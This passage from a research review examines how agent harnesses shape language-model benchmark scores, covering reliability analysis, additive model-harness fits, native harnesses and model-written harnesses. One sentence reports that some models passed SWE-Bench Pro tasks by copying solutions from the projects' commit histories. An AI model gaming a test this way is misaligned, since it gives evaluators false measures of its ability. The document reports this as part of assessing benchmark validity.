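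The 40-fold difference in tokens is probably a counting error. Goose's figure implies that it used about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, including its instructions, tool definitions and the history so far. The instructions and tool definitions alone take 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness. Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap, though they consider the ratio robust.

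Yao and colleagues counted all input and output tokens in Harness-Bench and found that OpenCode used only about a third more per task than Goose. Liu and Han found that their most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

The time limit may also have affected the success rates. It ended 15 of OpenCode's 100 runs, and some of those might have succeeded with a few more minutes. OpenHands also had a 40-turn limit, which it reached in 17 runs.

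Wang and colleagues counted how many runs would have produced an answer by earlier cutoffs. On the clinical calculations, the gap in answer rates between harnesses narrowed from 49 to 29 points as the time allowed increased. Short time limits can therefore make harnesses seem more different than longer limits would. The gap in scores, however, stayed at 4 to 5 points because most answers were wrong.

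### Changing the harness or running it again

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated at least some runs for every model so they could compare harness effects with run-to-run noise.

On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, rerunning the same agent changed the result between pass and fail on a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed the result on 13% of tasks, while changing the model did so on 26%. These percentages count both passes that became failures and failures that became passes, which mostly cancel out in the total score.

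On the other 445 tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Individual pairings could differ much more. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in OpenCode on both runs, but 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

### Choosing which result to use

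The table shows the main differences in design.

| Study | Spread of models | Quality range of harnesses | Task type | Budget and runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models with nearly equal scores | Minimal to full versions of one design | 100 coding tasks | 50 steps; 2 runs |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus 2 and 3 native harnesses | 54 varied benchmarks | 3 runs |
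| Wang and colleagues | 5 open models, 26 to 120 billion parameters | 5 product harnesses | 107 medical tasks | 1 hour; 3 runs |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 models, with averages up to 24 points apart | 7 general-purpose harnesses, one much weaker | 350 coding tasks | 1 hour; 3 runs |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 models, 8 of them within 5 points | 7 product harnesses, two of which suit Qwen badly | 274 office and software tasks | 150 turns; 1 run |
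| Starace | 5 models, from Claude Haiku to leading models | Basic loop and 2 planning harnesses, with different tools | 139 assistant questions | Reasoning off; 3 attempts |
| Vats and Golev | 2 similar models | 3 open-source harnesses | 50 command-line tasks | 15 minutes; 1 run |
| Liu and Han | 7 models, from a small open model to Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 established coding harnesses | 490 coding tasks | Limits varied; 1 to 3 runs |

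Harbor is the best guide for deciding whether to replace a small, cheap model with a leading one, because its models differ as much as those two do and its tasks are so varied. It is much less useful for choosing between two leading models. Harness-Bench is more relevant to that choice because its eight models are similar. In that comparison, the harness accounted for almost as much variance as the model.

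A developer choosing a coding harness for an existing model should start with Liu and Han's results. Established harnesses will probably score within a few points of each other, so the developer should compare costs and check for specific faults, such as cutting off replies. For small open models on specialised work, Wang and colleagues' results suggest checking first whether the agent finishes and submits an answer.

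Zhang and colleagues' grid instead measures how much a developer can gain by improving a very simple harness. The GAIA study is most useful as a warning to check that two harnesses have the same tools before attributing a difference in performance to anything else.

A forecaster who knows the model but not the harness needs to know how many points scores differ between harnesses, rather than what share of the variance the harness explains. In Harness-Bench, if the forecast for each model had been exactly halfway between its scores with its best and worst harnesses, the largest error would have been between 2.5 and 4.8 points for nine of the ten models and almost 20 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

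## Whether a model ranking survives a change of harness

A model can lose several points in a new harness and keep its rank if its rivals lose about as many. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much model rankings on agent leaderboards depend on the harness. It uses generalizability theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed to measure how much a test result depends on the particular questions and examiners.

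### Signal or noise

The method starts with choosing whether to rank complete agents or models. Suppose Claude models do unusually well in Claude Code. A company choosing an agent wants the ranking to include that advantage, because the company will benefit from it. A researcher asking which model is stronger wants to exclude it, because it would disappear in another harness. This variation in scores is signal for the company but noise for the researcher, so the same leaderboard may be reliable for one of them but not the other.

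Reliability is the signal variance divided by the sum of signal and noise variance. For ranking models on one benchmark, with every model attempting every task in every harness, the formula is

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MH/n_H + σ²_e/(n_T·n_H))

There are n_T tasks and n_H harnesses. The signal, σ²_M, is the variance between the models' general abilities. σ²_MT measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and σ²_MH measures how much they differ in which harnesses suit them. σ²_e covers whatever is specific to a single run, including chance. The harness's own effect doesn't appear because it raises or lowers every model's score equally.

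In an invented benchmark, σ²_M and σ²_MT are both 1 and σ²_MH is 0.5. These variances are on the log-odds scale, where a logistic model assigns a single pass-or-fail result a variance, σ²_e, of π²/3, or about 3.29.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 2 | – | 0.80 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 0.92 |

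With two harnesses, the interaction contributes 0.5/2 = 0.25 to the noise however many tasks there are, so reliability can't exceed 1/1.25 = 0.80. Only adding harnesses shrinks that term. Running 50 tasks in eight harnesses gives a more reliable ranking than running 500 tasks in two, with fewer than half as many runs.

When ranking agents, the harness effect and the interaction between model and harness both count as signal. If the harness effect also has a variance of 0.5, the signal variance is 2. The only noise is the task-related variance divided by the number of tasks. If harnesses differ as much as models do in which tasks suit them, the reliability with 50 tasks is 0.95.

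*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends using the same or an equivalent harness for every model when comparing models, and letting the harness vary when comparing complete agents. A shared harness removes the harness's general effect from the comparison but doesn't reduce the interaction between model and harness, as in the first row of the table.

### Results from nine benchmarks

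Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. For each benchmark, they fitted a logistic model to the pass-or-fail results and used it to estimate the variances. The benchmarks include AssistantBench (time-consuming web searches), SciCode (scientific programming) and USACO (competition programming).

| Benchmark | Harnesses | Models | Agents | Reliability for agents | Reliability for models | Models, unlimited tasks |
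|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 3 | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | 3 | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 2 | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 2 | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
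| AssistantBench | 2 | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 2 | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks agents reliably, but the reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 across benchmarks. Unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would raise that reliability by at most 0.10, with the largest gain on tau-bench Airline. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, the gain would be 0.005.

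Hardy and colleagues also estimated the expected correlation between models' results in two different harnesses on the same tasks. It was lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947). If model abilities follow a normal distribution, changing the harness would reverse the order of about 45% of pairs of models on Online Mind2Web (30% to 50%), close to the 50% expected from shuffling them at random. On CORE-Bench Hard, it would reverse about 18% of pairs (10% to 28%).

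These correlations nearly match the reliabilities for models on the same two benchmarks, 0.148 and 0.841. The formulas give nearly equal values only when n_H is 1, so the published reliabilities seem to describe rankings from a single harness, even though each benchmark had two or three. Averaging each model's results over two harnesses would raise the reliabilities to roughly 0.26 and 0.91.

Reliable rankings also don't guarantee reliable scores. If a forecaster needs the score itself, the harness's general effect counts as noise too. In the invented example, with 50 tasks and two harnesses, adding that effect alone lowers reliability from 0.77 to 0.64. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with score reliability near zero on several.

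### How little two harnesses can establish

Some of these estimates rest on very little data. USACO has 13 models and 14 agents, so only one model ran in both harnesses. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell a strong model from one that happens to suit its harness, and the 0.375 probably depends heavily on the prior assumptions in the fit. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the counts imply that only two models ran in both harnesses. Donahue had found 14 such pairs on HAL, so the task-level data seem to leave out some runs.

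Estimating how much harnesses differ in general is even harder. If two harnesses are sampled at random and harness effects are normally distributed, the standard 95% interval for the variance of those effects runs from a fifth of the estimate to about 1,000 times it.

Hardy and colleagues partly got around this by fitting all nine benchmarks together. Harness abilities then had a standard deviation of 0.79 in log-odds, almost the same as the 0.78 for models. But the harness estimate was much less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 1.74, compared with 0.52 to 1.07 for models. A harness one standard deviation better than average could raise a 50% chance of success to anywhere from 51% to 85%. Fitting the benchmarks together doesn't help more because 11 of the 13 harnesses ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a harness is good in general or just suits that benchmark.

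The harnesses weren't a random sample either. On most benchmarks, the comparison was between HAL's general-purpose harness and a specialised one, as in many of Donahue's pairs. But that difference can't explain the lowest result, which came from Online Mind2Web, where both harnesses were built for web tasks.

The tau-bench Airline result has another problem. The reliability study's list of harnesses includes a "few-shot" harness that Kapoor and colleagues, who built HAL, excluded from their own analysis because leaked data had invalidated its results.

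*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to safety tests of five models in four harnesses on four benchmarks. It estimated the reliability of the models' combined safety scores at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. With so few models, the estimate is so uncertain that the ranking could be worthless or quite good.

Using the pooled fit, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in which tasks suit them. If so, changing the harness could change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total score about the same. Liu and Han's results suggest the opposite, since changing the model altered twice as many task results as changing the harness. Their three harnesses were all established coding products, so they may have been more alike than HAL's.

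### Predicting scores on other benchmarks

The pooled fit also estimates each model's ability, adjusted for the benchmarks and harnesses it ran with. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, because doing unusually well on one benchmark then raises a model's rank less. A reliability of 0.71 would take about 14 tasks per benchmark and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

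Most of the noise that remains after pooling comes from the harness. The formula for several benchmarks, with the fitted standard deviations, suggests that using three harnesses would raise reliability from about 0.75 to 0.88. The uncertainty about harnesses applies to this estimate too.

Hardy and colleagues tested the adjusted abilities by comparing them with model rankings on four benchmarks not used in the fit. As a baseline, they compared a plain average of each model's HAL scores with the same rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For SWE-bench Verified and tau²-bench, they first removed the closely related HAL benchmark and refitted the statistical model.

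| Outside benchmark | Models | Tau, plain average | Tau, adjusted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard v4 | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| tau²-bench | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Mean | – | 0.463 | 0.789 |

The adjusted ability agreed better on every benchmark, but on three of them the improvement comes from only a few pairs. On tau²-bench, it put 14 of the 15 pairs in the right order, while the plain average put 10 in the right order. The 95% interval for the improvement includes zero on each individual benchmark.

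The improvement may also have little to do with harnesses. Only nine of the 54 models ran on all nine benchmarks, and the plain average doesn't adjust for how hard each model's benchmarks were. The Epoch Capabilities Index does, so comparing the harness-adjusted method with an index of that kind would show how much adjusting for the harness adds. The test also used models from the same period as those in the fit, so it isn't a backtest.

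### Predicting a pairing nobody has run

Ge and colleagues can predict a model's results in one harness from its results in another, because their logistic formula has separate ability terms for the model and the harness. For example, if the data include GPT-5 in OpenHands and several other models in both OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, the fitted formula can predict GPT-5's results in mini-SWE-agent.

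They fitted the abilities and the difficulty of each task together, using public records of which tasks each agent solved on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark in which agents make software run faster. To predict the difficulty of a task that no agent had attempted, they had language models rate it on 15 features, such as how complex the fix is. They then used linear regression to estimate the difficulty from these ratings and an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the task's text.

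Predictions are scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows an upper limit, from a fit that included the results to be predicted.

| Held-out results | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Prediction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-harness pairings | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
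| Model-harness pairings | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| A whole benchmark (ratings only) | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| A whole benchmark (ratings only) | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

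Predictions are close to the upper limit for new pairings but well below it for new tasks. The ratings also depend on information that a forecaster may not have. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.786 when the ratings were based on the task description alone and 0.845 when they also used the repository, tests and reference solution.

Most of the AUC for new pairings comes from differences in task difficulty. A baseline that gives every agent the same chance on a task, equal to the average success rate of other agents, already reaches an AUC of 0.852. Ge and colleagues don't report how well a version that includes model ability but not harness ability does on new pairings, so we can't tell how much of the gain over the baseline comes from the harness.

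In another experiment, they held out 30 pairings on SWE-bench Verified and compared each agent's predicted ability with the ability estimated from the full benchmark. The average error was 0.79 in log-odds, about the same as from running the agent on ten random tasks. If tasks vary in difficulty as much as HAL's do, an error of that size is roughly 11 points on the benchmark for an agent that solves half the tasks. Two capable coding harnesses typically differ by only about 4 points, so the prediction is too imprecise to choose between them.

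### What adding the two abilities leaves out

In an additive model, switching harnesses changes every AI model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Qwen3.8-27B did not fit this pattern in Harness-Bench, where its performance gap between OpenCode and Goose was at least four times as wide as any other model's gap between harnesses. An additive model fitted without Qwen's Goose results would have predicted a much smaller gap.

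Ge and colleagues tested a formula in which each model has its own sensitivity to the harness. On individual results held out at random, its AUC was 0.939, the same as for adding the model's and harness's abilities. But using only the larger of the two abilities, an implausible account of how agents work, gave 0.937. The AUC barely distinguishes these formulas, so it is weak evidence that interactions between model and harness are unimportant.

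Model abilities estimated from the full Terminal-Bench data have a correlation of 0.974 with abilities estimated from Terminus 2 runs alone. This is some evidence that the estimates don't depend much on the harness, but the two sets were bound to agree to some extent because about a third of the pairings in the full data are Terminus 2 runs.

Harness ability estimates are harder to trust. Of the 72 harnesses in the four-benchmark fit, 46 appear only once, and a harness that ran once with a strong model tends to get a high rating. Claude Code ranks 65th, slightly below Terminus 2, based entirely on results from Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the repaired version 2.1, all three Claude models that ran in both harnesses scored higher with Claude Code.

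The success of simple addition is compatible with the low reliabilities on HAL because the studies compared different ranges of models. Abilities in the four-benchmark fit run from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while in the pooled HAL fit about 95% of models would fall within a range of 3 units. The two scales aren't identical, but the difference is large. A wide range of abilities makes any interaction small by comparison. In the invented example, quadrupling σ²_M would raise the reliability of a single-harness ranking from 0.63 to 0.87. A change of harness is therefore unlikely to put GPT-3.5 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it may well reorder two models released in the same month.

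The method can't predict results for a model or harness that is missing from the data, and it leaves out agents that use several models. To use it for a future model, a forecaster would have to predict the model's ability by other means and then add the harness's ability to it. Ge and colleagues warn that adding the two may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

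## What share of agent capability the weights determine

Wang and colleagues attributed about 58% of the variance in agents' scores on medical tasks to the model. This share describes how scores vary across agents, not how much of an agent's capability the weights supply. No such percentage exists for a single agent.

Suppose an agent solves 60% of a benchmark. Its model would solve nothing without a harness, because it couldn't open a file or run a command, and the harness would solve nothing with a model that writes random text. Removing either part lowers the score by all 60 points, so by this test each part is responsible for the whole score. The Shapley value from game theory gives shares that add up to 100% by averaging each part's contribution over both orders of adding them, but those shares are 50% each for every agent, however good its model or harness.

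### Variance and causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) made this argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. When two bricklayers work on the same wall, counting the bricks each has laid is a fair way to divide the credit. That doesn't work if one of them only prepares mortar for the other, because comparing amounts of mortar and brick wouldn't show who contributed more.

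Researchers who can't divide one plant's height between its genes and its soil often analyse the variation among many plants instead. The formula has the same form as the one for agents, with genotypes in place of models and environments in place of harnesses:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one individual's trait value and μ is the population average. G is the average for everyone with that genotype, E is the average for everyone in that environment, GE is the interaction between genotype and environment, and e is the remainder. Lewontin objects that this formula divides up deviations from an average rather than the trait itself. The result also depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population, just as the shares for agents depend on which models and harnesses a study includes.

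A trait can therefore have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when the environment changes. Similarly, if an evaluator runs every model in one harness, the model's share of the variance between agents is 100% by construction, but a different harness could still change the scores. ARC Prize's Standard scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from such a comparison, and moving GPT-6 Astra to the Provider Adapter harness raised its score at maximum effort by 36 points.

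Variance shares also can't predict how the total variance will change when a source of variation is removed. Suppose model A scores 60% in two harnesses, while model B scores 20% in the first and 60% in the second. The variance of the four scores is 300. Using only the first harness raises the variance to 400, and using only the second lowers it to zero.

Lewontin's one exception is the case where the two effects simply add. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the analysis does describe causes. Ge and colleagues' formula assumes that model and harness effects add in this way on a log-odds scale. The formula seems to work well enough for many pairings, but Qwen3.8-27B's poor results in Goose don't fit it.

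### What happens if one part is replaced

Lewontin recommends studying the "norm of reaction", a table of the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. The equivalent for agents is a table of every model's score in every harness. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, list Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores that include these four:

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus-KIRA |
|---|---|---|
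| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 74.7% |

Replacing Haiku with Opus adds 30.5 points in Claude Code and 41.0 in Terminus-KIRA. Replacing Claude Code with Terminus-KIRA adds 6.2 points for Haiku and 16.7 for Opus. Apart from noise and the benchmark's faulty tasks, each figure measures the effect of changing either the model or the harness while keeping the other fixed.

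Changing both the model and the harness raises the score by 47.2 points. The model accounts for 65% of that gain if we count its change first, and 87% if we count the harness change first. Neither order is more correct, because about 10 of the points appear only when the better model and the better harness are used together.

The weights determine one score for each harness. A company buying an agent needs the score for the harness it will use. Someone assessing how dangerous a model could become needs the highest score any harness could produce, which nobody can be sure of because better harnesses may appear after the model's release.

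Even a complete table wouldn't show what caused the results in it. In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, Taylor (2006) criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the distinction between effects and measurable factors. The 16.7-point gain for Opus is an effect, and the table doesn't identify the factor behind it, which might be a better way of summarising history.

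### Harness gains expressed as time

OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month. At that rate, the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from the Claude Code harness equal about six weeks of progress. The higher of the two scores behind that gain is disputed, and if it should be 52% rather than 55.4%, the gain equals less than four weeks.

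However, better models account for only part of the 7 points a month. GPT-5 came out before the benchmark did, and Deng and colleagues list it at 41.8%, above the 23.3% at the start of OpenAI's period. Better harnesses and settings may therefore account for about 18 of the 57 points. The remaining 39 points come to about 5 a month, which would make the 9.5-point gain equal to two months of progress. A trend built from scores in one harness, such as those CAIS collects, would avoid much of this problem.

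Progress in percentage points also can't stay linear as scores approach 100%. On a log-odds scale, a 9.5-point gain equals about five weeks of the same trend when scores rise from 45.9% to 55.4%, but about ten weeks when they rise from 80.3% to 89.8%.

The faulty tasks affect the conversion too. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% are broken comes from two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. In the first, agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

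Tasks that were impossible for every agent would shrink the harness gain and the monthly growth by the same proportion, so the six-week estimate would still hold. Undeserved passes are a bigger problem. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. If newer models copy more often, real progress was slower than 7 points a month, and a genuine harness gain of the same size would equal more than six weeks of progress.

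An older approach converts gains into training compute instead. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement as the extra training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. They surveyed tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of selecting among answers, and data generation. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

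If training compute grew fourfold a year, a fivefold gain would equal about 14 months of growth in compute. This is much longer than six weeks partly because it counts only compute. The same gain would equal less time on a trend that included better algorithms and post-training. Many of the enhancements also started from a model with no tools, whereas the Opus 4.5 comparison started from a working harness. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and their measure depends on a reliable relationship between compute and scores, which developers' growing use of post-training has weakened.

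### Models trained inside a harness

Replacing the harness separates its effect from that of the weights only if the old harness did not influence the weights. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers may train a model on particular conventions for using tools, so some harnesses can suit it better than others.

Some native harnesses have large leads over third-party ones. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study built around GPT-5.4, reports Terminal-Bench 2 scores of 71.9% for Codex, 62.9% for Terminus 2 and 47.2% for OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues cite 58.6% for Grok 4 in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in a harness from its developer, xAI. But Lin and colleagues' simplest harness, with only a shell tool, scored 69.7%, almost as much as Codex. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in Claude Code, its native harness, than in four of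 the five other harnesses that Lee and colleagues list from the public leaderboard.

As in Shi and colleagues' comparison, a native harness's lead may not come from training. A test needs two models, A and B, each run in both native harnesses:

T = [y(A, h_A) − y(A, h_B)] − [y(B, h_A) − y(B, h_B)]

Here y is the score, and h_A and h_B are the harnesses native to models A and B. If h_A is better by 5 points for both models, both brackets equal 5 and T is zero. A positive T means the models do relatively better in their own harnesses. The native leads above give only the first bracket. The clearest sign of a training effect is still GPT-6 Astra's drop in score on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discards its earlier reasoning, because OpenAI trains its models with that reasoning available.

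*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters to edit its harness as well as solve tasks. To test how such a model would perform in a different harness, an evaluator can swap the harness after training, or a developer can train the model in the other harness from the start. Swapping after training will usually make the other harness look worse, because the weights have not adapted to it.

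Lewontin describes a similar problem with human traits. Genes affect skin colour, skin colour can affect how employers treat people, and that treatment affects income. An analysis of variance would count the resulting differences in income as genetic. In the same way, if strong models run only in their developers' excellent harnesses, an analysis that ignores harnesses will attribute the harnesses' contribution to the weights as well.

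### Harnesses that models write

Models can also affect the harness. In Lee and colleagues' method, Meta-Harness, Claude Opus 4.6 runs in Claude Code, reads the code, scores and run records of every earlier attempt, and then writes new versions of the harness. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the Meta-Harness search started from Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA and produced a harness that scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier harness. Each gain is about two tasks out of 89, which is small enough to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also used the same tasks for the search and the final score.

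Their evidence on transfer between models is better. They searched for a way to retrieve solved maths problems as examples, chose the best method using GPT-OSS-20B, and tested it on 200 new problems. Compared with no retrieval, the method raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B and four other models by 1.6 to 8.7 points, with an average of 4.7. A standard keyword search scored only 1.3 points lower on average, so it gave most of that benefit.

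Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to solve tasks, analyse the runs and edit the harness. Each edit came with a prediction of which tasks it would fix, and the system reversed edits that failed. Ten rounds raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. The final score is probably somewhat too high as well, because Lin and colleagues picked the best round using the same tasks they report results on.

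They then gave the finished harness to other models without further changes:

| Model | Starting harness | Finished harness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |

GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points at two other reasoning settings. The improvements seem to transfer between models, but this was seen on the same 89 tasks used to develop the harness. A hint that helps GPT-5.4 with one of those tasks may also help DeepSeek with it. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks played no part in developing the harness, the finished version used 12% fewer tokens than the starting one but scored about the same (75.6% versus 75.2%).

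Credit is also hard to divide among the parts of a harness. Adding only the new memory to the starting harness raised the score by 5.6 points, adding only the new tools raised it by 3.3, and adding only the new control code between the model and tools raised it by 2.2. Those gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness raised the score by 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to several components prompting the agent to repeat the same checks.

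*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Lin and colleagues' method on tasks that weren't used to revise the harness. It used 45 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks to revise the harness, 10 to choose the best revision and 34 to test it. The average score of three models was 63.2% both before and after the revision. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. It also wasn't an exact repeat of Lin and colleagues' work, because the part of the method that looks up existing agents' techniques was switched off.

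The paper also compared revising the harness with spending the same effort on more attempts. Without access to the tests, making five attempts and letting the model choose one raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while revising the harness lowered it to 67.4%.

Results on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games were very different. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let the agent revise its harness while playing, and it wrote tools such as one that compares successive frames of the game. With the same budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5% with these revisions and 43.3% without them. The 34-point gain can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone, because Opus wrote the tools and the original harness allowed it to do so. *Evo-Bench* (2026) treats harness writing as a separate capability and measures how much different models can improve one shared harness for a fixed model.

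### Whether harness gains shrink as models improve

If stronger models take over work that harnesses used to do, the harness should matter less with each generation. The gap between simple and elaborate harnesses on SWE-bench Verified has narrowed, which fits this view. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on that benchmark's leaderboard, where moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model.

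In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for two weaker ones. GPT-5.4-mini improved on all four benchmarks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the more capable of the two, improved on essentially one and got worse on tasks it already handled well. The paper's explanation is that harnesses mostly help a model use abilities it already has but applies unreliably, such as keeping to an answer format.

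Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that better models make fewer errors but still depend on the harness for feedback when they make one, and they note that Anthropic redesigned Claude Code's components as its models improved instead of removing them. The redesign shows that developers still find harnesses useful, but it doesn't show that the gains are as large as before. The Terminal-Bench scores above support their view more strongly, since switching from Claude Code to Terminus-KIRA raised Opus's score by more than twice as many points as Haiku's. In Lin and colleagues' transfer test, the weakest of the three models also gained the least.

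Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the gain from a better harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses on small models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, success rates rose from 66.4% to 96.8% in the leading harness, Mingbird, and from 17.2% to 89.3% in another, pi. Mingbird's lead over pi fell from 49 percentage points to 7.5, but the share of pi's failures that it avoided grew from 59% to 70%. With the weakest harness removed, the spread among the other four showed no clear trend with model size. The study concludes that a fair test needs tasks on which the largest model doesn't score close to 100%, and at least two model families at each size.

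The harness's effect also depends on the kind of task. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. For fixing reported bugs, OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models, although the gains didn't fall steadily as models got stronger. On open-ended work, such as writing a whole repository, only the stronger models could reliably use OpenCode's extra features. As models improve, harness gains may therefore shrink on familiar benchmarks but stay large on the harder tasks that developers attempt next.

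There is also a theoretical reason to expect some gains from harnesses to last as models improve. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out every step of a harness's procedure but not represent the whole computation in its weights. The experiments use harnesses that search through possible solutions and backtrack from dead ends, then train a model of the same size to imitate the original model and harness together. A larger model, or one that reasons for longer, might learn to do without that harness, but the same limit could then apply to a more demanding harness built around the larger model.
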